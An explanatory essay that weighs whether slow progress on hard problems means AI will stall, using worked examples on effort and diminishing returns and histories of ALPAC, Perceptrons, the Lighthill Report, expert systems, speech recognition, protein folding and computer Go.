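# Does slow progress on hard problems mean that AI will stall?

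## What the argument claims and what it leaves out

Researchers, economists and investors disagree about what follows when progress in artificial intelligence (AI) slows down. In recent years much of the field's money has gone into large language models, programs such as the ones behind ChatGPT that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write software and work through problems. Some observers see little progress on the problems these systems still can't solve and conclude that AI will stall. Others reply that research in most fields gets harder over time, and that for decades people have made up for this by adding money, talent and computing power.

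AI as a field can advance quickly even while one approach to building it runs into limits. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, listed as its first finding that AI capability "is not plateauing". In November, the expert panel of AI100, a Stanford study that reviews the field every five years, concluded that scaling (building systems with ever more computing power and data) is running into limits on both. But Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the same panel called the pace of the past five years unprecedented.

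Part of the disagreement comes from loose wording. In a *slowdown*, progress continues at a lower rate. In a *stall*, progress on some chosen measure stays close to zero for years. Talk of AI "hitting a wall" can mean either, and people sometimes read it into even milder claims. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam doubts that AI systems improving their own successors will set off a runaway acceleration, and calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, so someone can reject the explosion without predicting a stall or even a slowdown.

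### The two arguments

The stall argument, in its bare form, runs like this:

1. The problems that remain in AI are harder than the ones researchers have solved.
2. Recent progress on them is slow.
3. So AI will stall.

The effort argument answers it:

1. The effort going into AI keeps growing.
2. Growing effort has offset rising difficulty before.
3. So progress will continue.

*Effort* here covers everything people put into making progress: researchers, money, computing power and data.

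Slow progress on hard problems implies that AI will stall only if effort does not grow enough to make up for the harder problems and no better method replaces the present one. Past success implies continued progress only if effort can keep growing and the returns to it do not collapse. Most of the disagreement is about these assumptions, which often go unstated.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, came close to spelling out what a stall would take. In remarks that Landymore quotes in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Bengio saw "a clear possibility" of a wall, which he described as a difficulty that nobody foresees and that nobody finds a way to solve quickly. By this description, an unforeseen difficulty would not be a wall if researchers solved it quickly. Bengio thought a wall unlikely and called it "a minority scenario".

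The difficulty of some problems can also support the more modest conclusion that AI's economic impact will be limited. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* claims that the hardest problems limit how far AI can transform the economy, and that social and economic hurdles may hold back its impact even if the technology keeps improving. Both claims could be true while AI advances every year, so forecasting a stall from them requires further assumptions about effort and method.

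*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on the Progress Forum, applies the effort argument to technology as a whole. Ideas get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them and put more into the search, and the rate of growth depends on the balance. Growth has sped up over the long run, so the means of finding ideas have generally improved faster than the difficulty has risen, and the post gives no reason to expect a change. But it also concedes that growth has been slower over the last fifty years or so, partly because of that balance. Effort can therefore fall behind difficulty for half a century even if it keeps up over millennia, so the long-run record is limited evidence for a forecast about AI in the next ten years. Two writers debated the same question on an online forum in 2022, when one thought the easy gains were gone and the other expected money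 and talent to offset the difficulty.

### What more effort buys

*Diminishing returns* means that each further unit of effort produces less progress than the one before. In a November 2024 post on Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner gave the example of a person who learns a good deal of economics by reading and absorbing ten well-chosen books. Sumner doubted that a hundred more books would even double that person's knowledge. He suspected that language models respond to additional text in much the same way, and so expected slower progress towards superhuman AI than its enthusiasts did.

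The pseudonymous writer gwern replied in the comments that this should not have surprised anyone in the field: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers had measured how fast the returns fell and had designed their models around the measurements. For gwern, the question was whether returns had begun to fall *faster* than forecast, and why, which is a better question than whether they diminish at all.

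Economists measure the same phenomenon with *research productivity*, the rate of progress divided by research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their research productivity. If productivity halves while the number of researchers doubles, growth stays the same. The OECD points out in its discussion of the framework that if ideas were not getting harder to find, a constant number of researchers should be enough for exponential improvement. It adds that many people frame the matter differently.

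An example with invented numbers shows how strongly progress depends on the growth of effort. Suppose each step forward in a field takes twice the effort of the last, so the first four steps take 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. The field puts in 1 unit of effort in its first period, and we vary how much it puts in during later periods.

| Effort per period | Steps done by period 10 | By period 20 | By period 30 | Total effort by period 30 |
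|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 3 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Doubles every two periods | 5 | 10 | 15 | about 65,500 |
| Doubles every period | 10 | 20 | 30 | about 1.07 billion |

If each step takes twice as much effort as the one before and effort stays flat, the first step takes one period, the second two, the third four, and the tenth 512. Progress continues, but the fifth step arrives sixteen periods after the fourth, and an observer would reasonably call that wait a stall. If effort doubles every period, each period's effort exactly covers the next step, and the pace stays constant. If effort doubles every two periods (1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 and so on), the wait between steps grows from one period to one and a half, then to one and three-quarters, and approaches two, so progress slows to half its original pace and stays there.

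Research productivity halves at every step in all three rows, so a fall in productivity alone does not show which row a field is in. Computer chips are a real example of the steady row. The density of components kept doubling even though each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to Bloom and colleagues.

The last column shows a problem for the effort argument. Thirty steady steps take about a billion times as much effort as the first step alone, and no field can keep multiplying its effort like that. Suppose effort doubles for ten periods, reaching 512 units per period, and then stops growing. The eleventh step takes two periods, the twelfth four and the thirteenth eight, though progress was perfectly regular for the first ten periods and gave no sign of the slowdown. Progress can also slow while effort is still growing. If each step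 starts to take four times as much effort as the last instead of twice as much, effort that doubles every period produces only one step every two periods. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. Growth that fast can offset a great deal of added difficulty, so it matters how long it can last.

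### When one method levels off

The stall argument's other unstated assumption is that no better method will appear. An *S-curve* is the path of a single method that improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. A field with several methods can keep improving if a new one begins its own S-curve before the old one levels off.

Language models are an example, because developers make them in stages. In the first stage, *pretraining*, developers have the model repeatedly predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. They check progress by calculating the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is easier to picture. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain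 as a fair choice between two tokens.

Pretraining takes a great deal of *compute*, the arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. A Stanford (2026) review of emerging technologies cites reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was trained on about 25,000 specialised chips running for about 100 days. At $10,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost $250 million.

After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which they give the model tasks and reward good answers or completed work, making similar behaviour more likely. They have used it to build *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, describes pretraining as the source of a model's underlying intelligence and later techniques as ways to draw out its latent abilities.

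Techniques applied after pretraining can add a great deal of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, so loss alone would suggest little or no progress between them, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general scale of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

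*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) bases a forecast on this pattern. It fits one S-curve to the abilities that models get from pretraining and another to those they get from reasoning. On this fit, the pretraining curve passed its steepest point just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The reasoning curve would pass its steepest point in the near future, and capabilities would then plateau. The paper acknowledges that its model has "baked into" it the idea that progress levels off unless significant breakthroughs happen. An S-curve always levels off, so fitting one to the data can help to estimate when a plateau would come but cannot show that one will come. Showing that would require evidence that no new source of abilities will add a third curve.

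The AI100 panel drew a different conclusion from the same shift. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thinks that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. This too is a bet, because new methods have often replaced old ones in AI, but there is no guarantee that the next one will arrive when it is needed.

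### Slow by which measure?

The stall argument also has a stated premise, that recent progress is slow, and whether this is true depends a good deal on how progress is measured. Researchers usually measure it with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test problems that lets them compare one model with another. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, models soon learn to ace a new benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one, and nobody can join the two sets of scores into one long trend line.

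A benchmark that reports the percentage of correct answers has a ceiling of 100%, so scores must flatten as they approach it, however fast ability grows. If a model starts at 50% correct and its developer halves its errors every year, its scores over the next four years will be 75%, 87.5%, 93.75% and just under 97%. The yearly gain shrinks from 25 points to about 3, so on a chart progress appears to be stalling even though the errors keep halving.

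The points near the ceiling can even be worth more than the ones lower down. In a ten-step job where any mistake ruins the result and mistakes on different steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time almost never succeeds, and one that gets each step right 75% of the time succeeds about 6% of the time. Moving from 90% to 95% per step raises the success rate from about 35% to about 60%.

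Still, the ceiling does not explain every flattening curve. An older projection from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated how often AI-written programs would pass their tests as the computing budget rose: about 65% at $10 million, 75% at $100 million, 80% at $1 billion and 90% at $1 trillion. Progress looks steadier when measured by failures instead of passes, since each tenfold increase in budget removes between a fifth and three-tenths of the remaining failures. But halving failures from 20% to 10% still takes a thousandfold increase, so returns are diminishing. The projection assumed a fixed method, and CSET noted that record pass rates at the time already beat these figures because people had found more inventive ways to use the models.

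Loss also has a lower limit because some of what people write is unpredictable. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that nobody knows where that limit is. As models approach it, improvement in loss will appear to slow, while smaller gains should correspond to larger jumps in ability. That may well be right, but it makes a flat loss curve hard to interpret. A method that can no longer improve the models would produce much the same curve as one nearing the limit, and only the models' performance on actual tasks could distinguish the two.

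One way to avoid the ceiling is to use a scale without one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collected tasks ranging from a second's work for a software developer to a full day's work for an expert, and graded each by how long it takes a skilled human. Tasks can always be made longer, although someone has to keep writing them. METR has since studied the pace of development inside a company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The premise that progress is slow fits late 2026 badly. It fitted several earlier periods much better, and in two of them funders concluded that AI would stall and cut their funding.

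## 1966 to 1993: hard problems, broken promises and two funding cuts

Machine translation was the first area of AI that funders stopped supporting because progress on a hard problem was slow. For about a decade, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded research on programs to translate foreign scientific papers, mostly Russian, into English. In April 1964, at the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them.

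### The ALPAC report on machine translation

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as turning the original into useful English without any human translating or editing. It found that nobody had yet achieved this for general scientific text, and that no such translation was "in immediate prospect". When Georgetown University's project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the results. The corrected translations took slightly longer to produce than ordinary human ones and cost more. In a reading test on physics papers, people given raw machine output read 21% more slowly and scored 29% lower on comprehension than people given human translations.

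ALPAC also compared new output with old. In 1954 Georgetown and IBM had demonstrated a program on short, simple sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal." Ten years later, four systems translated a Russian article on space biology, and the results were harder to read than the 1954 sentences. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging". John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, objects to this comparison in *ALPAC* (1996), because Georgetown and IBM had built the 1954 program for a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems were given unprepared text and two of them were still experimental. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of ten years' progress, though it explains why the demonstration had misled people.

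ALPAC's case rested on need and cost as well as difficulty. The committee found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force's machine-aided translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words. The committee said it might have taken a different attitude if there had been a pressing need.

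ALPAC was right about the programs of its day, and its forecast was fairly careful. It thought quick success was very unlikely but did not rule it out, and it wanted research on language to continue as science. In a statement printed with the report, the chairman, John Pierce, estimated that this research would cost $2.5 million to $3 million a year. ALPAC calculated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years, or about $2 million a year, so Pierce was asking for more money than before, for a different purpose.

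Readers remembered the report's criticism but not its request. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that it was hopeless. He also thinks the famous $20 million figure is too high, because much of the money went to computer equipment and other work, and that the true figure may be nearer $12 million to $13 million.

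### Dreyfus and the easy problems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus generalised the lesson of the misleading demonstration in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and in the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He saw the same pattern across AI, with quick success on simple tasks followed by diminishing returns and disappointment. The early programs played games, proved theorems in logic or handled a few kinds of sentence, all tasks where someone can state the rules and list every relevant fact in advance. Everyday understanding requires people to work out which facts matter, and Dreyfus argued that they do not do this by following rules. He concluded that success on the easy tasks was no evidence that researchers were part of the way to the hard ones, and joked that by the optimists' reasoning the first person to climb a tree could claim progress towards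 reaching the Moon.

SHRDLU, a celebrated program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for a 1971 thesis, supports the argument. It held a typed conversation about coloured blocks on a simulated table and correctly answered some intricate questions about them. Many researchers hoped that its techniques would extend to language in general, but the techniques did not. Winograd later said that the published dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program never worked reliably even in its tiny world, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM).

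Dreyfus was less convincing when he treated the limits of hand-written rules as limits on what computers could do. His argument gives a reason to doubt that more rules will produce everyday understanding, but it doesn't apply to a program that learns from examples without anyone stating the rules. Some of his easier predictions also soon proved wrong. He had been scornful of chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one from MIT. Still, in lecture slides, Haigh credits Dreyfus and other critics with part of the field's shift in the 1970s from methods of reasoning to ways of representing knowledge.

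### What *Perceptrons* proved

Some researchers were already building machines that learned from examples. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt had developed the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons. In its basic form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights after mistakes. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such a network can and cannot compute.

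The best-known limit takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each on (1) or off (0), and should answer "yes" when exactly one is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t.

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t is at least 0.
- With only the first on, the answer must be "yes", so a is greater than t.
- With only the second on, b must likewise be greater than t.
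- With both on, the total a + b is then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron answers "yes". The right answer is "no".

No choice of weights avoids this, so no amount of training will help.

Minsky and Papert proved much more general results of this kind. They studied perceptrons that apply many detectors to a picture, each covering a limited number of points, and then take a weighted vote. Such a perceptron can decide whether the number of dark points is odd or even only if at least one detector covers the entire picture. To decide whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs at least one detector that covers more and more points as the picture gets larger. Perceptrons were appealing because they combined many small observations that were easy to compute, but small observations are not enough for these two tasks.

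The theorems apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. A second layer solves the two-input problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a final unit answers "yes" when the first fires and the second does not. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do more, but there was no widely known way to train them at the time. Their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension to several layers would prove sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem.

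Many readers thought the book had settled the matter for all neural networks. Elaine Rich's 1983 AI textbook dismissed in two sentences the learning programs that start from random networks, because none had met with "any degree of success". Patrick Winston's textbook, the most widely used, never mentioned neural networks, according to Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM. The book's mathematics was correct, but researchers later trained networks with many layers, including today's language models.

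It is hard to say how much funding neural-network research lost because of the book, since the leading laboratories already preferred another approach. Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the founders of the laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon all favoured programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford.

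### Lighthill and combinatorial explosion

Symbolic programs had their own mathematical difficulty, which became the focus of the most influential attack on AI in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded British university research, asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside AI, to survey the field. The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

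According to Lighthill, one general cause of the field's disappointments was that researchers had failed to account for *combinatorial explosion*, the extremely fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a program plans a sequence of actions and has 10 options at every step, there are 10 possible plans of one step, 100 of two steps and 1,000 of three. For 20 steps there are 100 billion billion, and a computer that checked a million plans a second would need about 3 million years to check them all.

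Faster computers help little. A machine a thousand times faster would still need about 3,000 years. Because each extra step takes ten times the effort of the one before, it could look only three steps further ahead than the old machine in the same time. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

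Knowledge about the problem is a much better remedy. If the program can reject eight of the ten options at each step, only about a million plans remain, and the slow computer can check them in a second. Lighthill saw that the successful programs relied on this kind of knowledge. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, used detailed chemical knowledge. Chess programs used human judgments of what makes a position good, though even the best played only at the level of an experienced club amateur. Lighthill concluded that the intelligence came from the programmers.

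Lighthill sorted AI into three kinds of work: automation for practical purposes, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them, which was mostly building robots and general problem solvers. He saw respectable progress in automation and brain modelling but very little in the bridge. He expected the field to split over the next 25 years, with the useful parts joining engineering, psychology and biology. He reported that most people who had studied the subject thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the 20th century, and he declined to speculate about what might happen after that.

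This was a good forecast for general systems, but some of Lighthill's narrower judgments were much worse. He thought that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", and that machines could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary such as the ten digits. He was extending limits he had seen in small programs of the early 1970s to learning in general. The number of possible plans limits a program that has to try them all, but it is much less of a limit on one that learns which are worth trying.

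Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote a reply objecting to Lighthill's treatment of the bridge category. Sutherland renamed it basic research, said it had its own aim of finding the general mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour, and doubted that the other two kinds of work could flourish without it. Donald Michie, who led the largest British effort, at Edinburgh, also defended the field and asked for more money for computers. But his Edinburgh colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill.

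The council had its own reasons for wanting a sceptical survey, one being that British laboratories were asking for expensive American computers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses archives to show that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer on a report that was supposed to be independent. Funding for basic AI research in Britain then dried up quickly, according to Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*. An overview published with the online edition of the report dates the recovery to a review meeting in September 1982, whose findings fed into the government's Alvey programme. But in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after the report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

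### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that AI had no general loss of money and confidence from 1974 to 1980, the period many accounts call the first "AI winter". Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also appeared in books more and more often through the 1970s.

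These figures measure interest in AI, not grants or results, and they are compatible with real cuts at a few elite laboratories. Haigh accepts that any slowdown in ARPA money hurt those laboratories most, and suggests that people remember a general winter partly because researchers from those laboratories wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches.

Haigh also doubts that Lighthill's attack on one controversial British laboratory caused an international collapse. Another cause in the United States was a 1973 law that barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use. Congress passed it because, during the Vietnam era, it was worried about military influence over universities. The law made money harder to get for many kinds of basic research, however well the research was going.

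### Expert systems and the second cut

By the late 1970s many researchers had drawn the same lesson about knowledge as Lighthill, but they treated it as a research programme for AI. An *expert system* stores what a specialist knows as a set of if-then rules and applies them to new cases. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had helped build DENDRAL, promoted these systems. Specially trained engineers interviewed an expert, wrote candidate rules, tested them on known cases and traced each mistake back to the rules that caused it. Feigenbaum claimed that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could perform as well as a highly skilled professional.

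The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned customers' requirements into detailed configurations for the company's VAX computers. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Investors funded many new companies. Japan's government launched its Fifth Generation computing project, and Feigenbaum helped to persuade American politicians that it was a serious economic threat. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then renamed DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising military uses such as self-driving vehicles. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in their history of the programme, put the extra spending on computer research at about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

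Some researchers expected trouble. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the vehicles failed to work, the Japanese project went nowhere, the new companies collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

Much of it happened within five years. Companies that bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. That was still worth the money if DEC was saving anywhere near $40 million a year, but few companies were as large or had a problem as well suited to rule-based software. The market for expert-system software proved unsustainable. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle, and it later shifted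 its computing funding towards large-scale numerical calculation.

The disappointment with expert systems was justified. People had to write new rules by hand for each area, and the rules became expensive to keep up to date. But the loss of confidence spread well beyond expert systems. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, Haigh finds in Communications of the ACM, and he calls this two-decade slump the real AI winter. He cautions that this picture is largely British and American. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

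### Hard problems or lost effort?

Machine translation was in difficulty before the ALPAC report of 1966. Georgetown had received no new funding after 1963, and the projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had all ended by 1964. Two members of the ALPAC committee were former translation researchers who had already become disillusioned. Soon after the report, Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions still working on the problem. In *Machine Translation*, Locke (1975) still named computers' inability to predict meaning as the obstacle.

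But the loss of funding also mattered. Hutchins writes that American research fell behind while work in Europe and Japan progressed. One of the four systems whose poor output ALPAC had printed was probably a forerunner of Systran, a translation program that the European Commission adopted in 1976. General translation was still unsolved and would remain so for a long time, but continued work had produced rough translations that people could use. ALPAC's definition counted any human correction as failure, so little of this progress would have qualified as success.

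Expert systems are the clearest case of a large effort failing because the problems were hard. Money, staff and companies poured in during the early 1980s, and the cuts came after the method had disappointed, though Reagan-era budget cuts also contributed to DARPA's retreat. In the same programme, DARPA's work on speech recognition progressed well, and its vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon laid foundations for later self-driving cars. Judging the whole field by expert systems, its most heavily advertised method, would have missed this progress.

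Neural networks show the opposite danger. The theorems of 1969 ruled out one simple design, but the field largely stopped teaching the whole approach. More money alone would probably not have produced modern systems in the 1970s, because computers were far too slow and there was little training data. But because the approach was neglected, few people were looking for ways to train networks with several layers. Researchers who returned to the question in the 1980s often called their work machine learning or pattern recognition, because "artificial intelligence" had come to mean symbols and rules.

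## 1990 to 2020: AI problems that stood still and then gave way

Neural networks became central to AI after about 2010. Over the next decade they helped end long periods of slow progress in speech recognition, in predicting the shapes of proteins and in the board game Go. Researchers in all three fields had measured performance for years, so there is a record of how slow progress was, what experts concluded from it and what changed.

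### Speech recognition

Speech researchers judge a system by its *word error rate*, the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. One of their hardest standard tests was Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives the leading results up to 2015, and the last two rows of the table are Microsoft's results. The test recordings changed over the years, so the early rows are only roughly comparable with the later ones.

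| Year | Leading word error rate |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% |
| 2000 | 19.3% |
| 2004 | 15.2% |
| Early 2010s | 12–14% (several groups, with simpler systems) |
| 2015 | 8.0% |
| 2016 | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 5.1% |

*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) describes a "mid-2000s plateau of around 15%" in word error rate. In a 2010 essay on the "unrecognized death" of speech recognition, Robert Fortner argued that accuracy had flatlined in 2001. *Rest In Peas*, a reader's summary of the essay on Slashdot, applied this conclusion to AI as a whole, saying "Prospects for AI are dimmed." *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, repeated the claim that adding data or computing power had made no difference.

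Specialists were pessimistic too. In *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore and Marxer (2023) report surveys, held every six years from 1997, of people attending a leading speech workshop. One question asked when computers would transcribe speech as accurately as the average human transcriber. The median answer was 2020 in the 1997 survey, 2030 in 2003 and 2035 in 2009, so the goal stayed roughly 25 years away. In both 2003 and 2009, 19% answered "never". The 1997 results were so negative that the attendees agreed not to publish them because they feared the effect on funding agencies.

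Speech recognisers of that time had two main parts. An *acoustic model* scored very short slices of sound against thousands of possible speech fragments, and a *language model* gave higher scores to word sequences that are common in English. The acoustic model described each fragment with its own set of bell curves, fitted to recorded examples. Dividing speech into finer fragments left fewer examples of each. Saon and colleagues recall that IBM saw no gain from using more than about 10,000 fragments, and they suspect the shortage of examples was the reason.

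Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the bell curves with a neural network of many layers and kept much of the rest of the system. Errors on the same test fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. A network uses the same internal layers for every fragment, so examples of one help it to recognise the others, and IBM's later networks could use 32,000 fragments. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, wrote that the method had brought arguably the largest gain from any single technology in the field.

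More data then began to help. When IBM trained a similar pair of networks on 1,975 hours of calls instead of 262, and with more fragments, the error rate fell from 10.5% to 9.6%. Better language models, partly the result of training on more text, cut another IBM system's error rate from 9.3% to 8.0%. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) also credits the rapid improvement of graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. Fortner had described the old method fairly well, but his readers wrongly assumed that other methods would have the same limits.

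The plateau was over, but it is less clear whether computers had matched people. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured error rates of 5.8% for Microsoft's system and 5.9% for professional transcribers. IBM then had people transcribe the calls more carefully and got a human error rate of 5.1%, which Microsoft's system equalled in August 2017. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) doubted that such low error rates carry over to real conversations. The speech specialists Moore and Marxer surveyed in 2021 still did not expect human-level accuracy until 2030.

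### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have long wanted to predict the shape from the sequence. In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, a contest held every two years in which researchers predict structures that laboratories have already worked out but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and, according to the University of Virginia's *CASP Competitions*, measures the percentage of atoms in the chain's backbone that the prediction places close to their true positions.

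According to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, scores in this protein structure prediction contest reached about 60 by 2002 and then stagnated. On the hardest proteins, which have no close relative of known structure to copy, the best models' average score rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center, which runs the contest's website. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87.0 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall, according to Guinness. These are different kinds of averages, so they are not exactly comparable, but the jump is far too large for that to explain it.

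Moult said in 2020 that, after many stops and starts, he had wondered whether the field would ever get there. The plateau had in fact begun to give way before DeepMind entered, since the Center describes the gains of 2018 as "yet another substantial improvement". Three changes of method came one after another:

1. Researchers learned to find clues in evolution. If two parts of a chain touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing thousands of related sequences can show which parts are neighbours. Cheap DNA sequencing supplied the sequences.
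2. In 2018 DeepMind and others used deep neural networks to estimate the distances between parts of the chain, which say much more about the shape than a list of which parts touch. The networks also needed fewer related sequences.
3. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 went from the sequences to the full three-dimensional structure in one network, so DeepMind could train every step on the accuracy of the final shape.

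Compute mattered less in predicting protein structures than in Go. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on 16 specialised processors, roughly the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors. But the method depended on the public archive of protein structures, which experimenters had filled over about fifty years. A field can build up what it needs for its next advance while its scores stay flat. AlphaFold 2 did not solve the problem entirely. The Decoder, a news site, reports that it matched the accuracy of experiments on 70 of nearly 100 proteins in 2020.

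### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A weaker player can begin with extra stones on the board, called a handicap, so the handicap a program needs is a rough measure of its strength. The website computer-go.info lists matches between people and the leading programs. Professional ranks run from 1 dan to 9 dan.

| Date | Program | Human opponent | Handicap | Program's result |
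|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | three young players | 17 stones | won 3 of 3 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | three youth champions | 13 | won 2 of 3 |
| 1997 | HandTalk | three trainee professionals | 11 | won 2 of 3 |
| 1998–2000 | three programs | trainee professionals | 9 | lost all 9 games |
| 2008 | MoGo | 8-dan professional | 9 | won |
| 2012 | Zen | 9-dan professional | 4 | won |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | 9-dan professional | 4 | won |
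| October 2015 | AlphaGo | 2-dan professional | none | won 5 of 5 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, 9-dan | none | won 4 of 5 |

Single games are weak evidence, and people who studied a program could learn to exploit it. Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur of modest rank, beat HandTalk in 1998 while giving it a 17-stone handicap. Still, the results on the list are flat from the late 1990s to about 2006 and again from 2012 to 2015.

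Early Go programs gained little from faster computers. A chess program looks ahead through many sequences of moves and scores the positions they lead to, but Go has far more possible moves at each turn, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* concludes that faster processors had little effect on the programs' strength from about 2000 to 2006. In 2006 researchers introduced *Monte Carlo tree search*, in which the program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, counts which first moves win most often, and spends more of its next games on those moves. This method doesn't need a scoring formula, and a faster computer can play more games. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, Go programs then began to benefit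 again from Moore's law, the steady growth in what chips can do.

Neural networks arrived in computer Go in late 2014. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with two networks, one to suggest promising moves and another to estimate which side was winning. DeepMind first trained it on human games from an online server, then had it play against itself.

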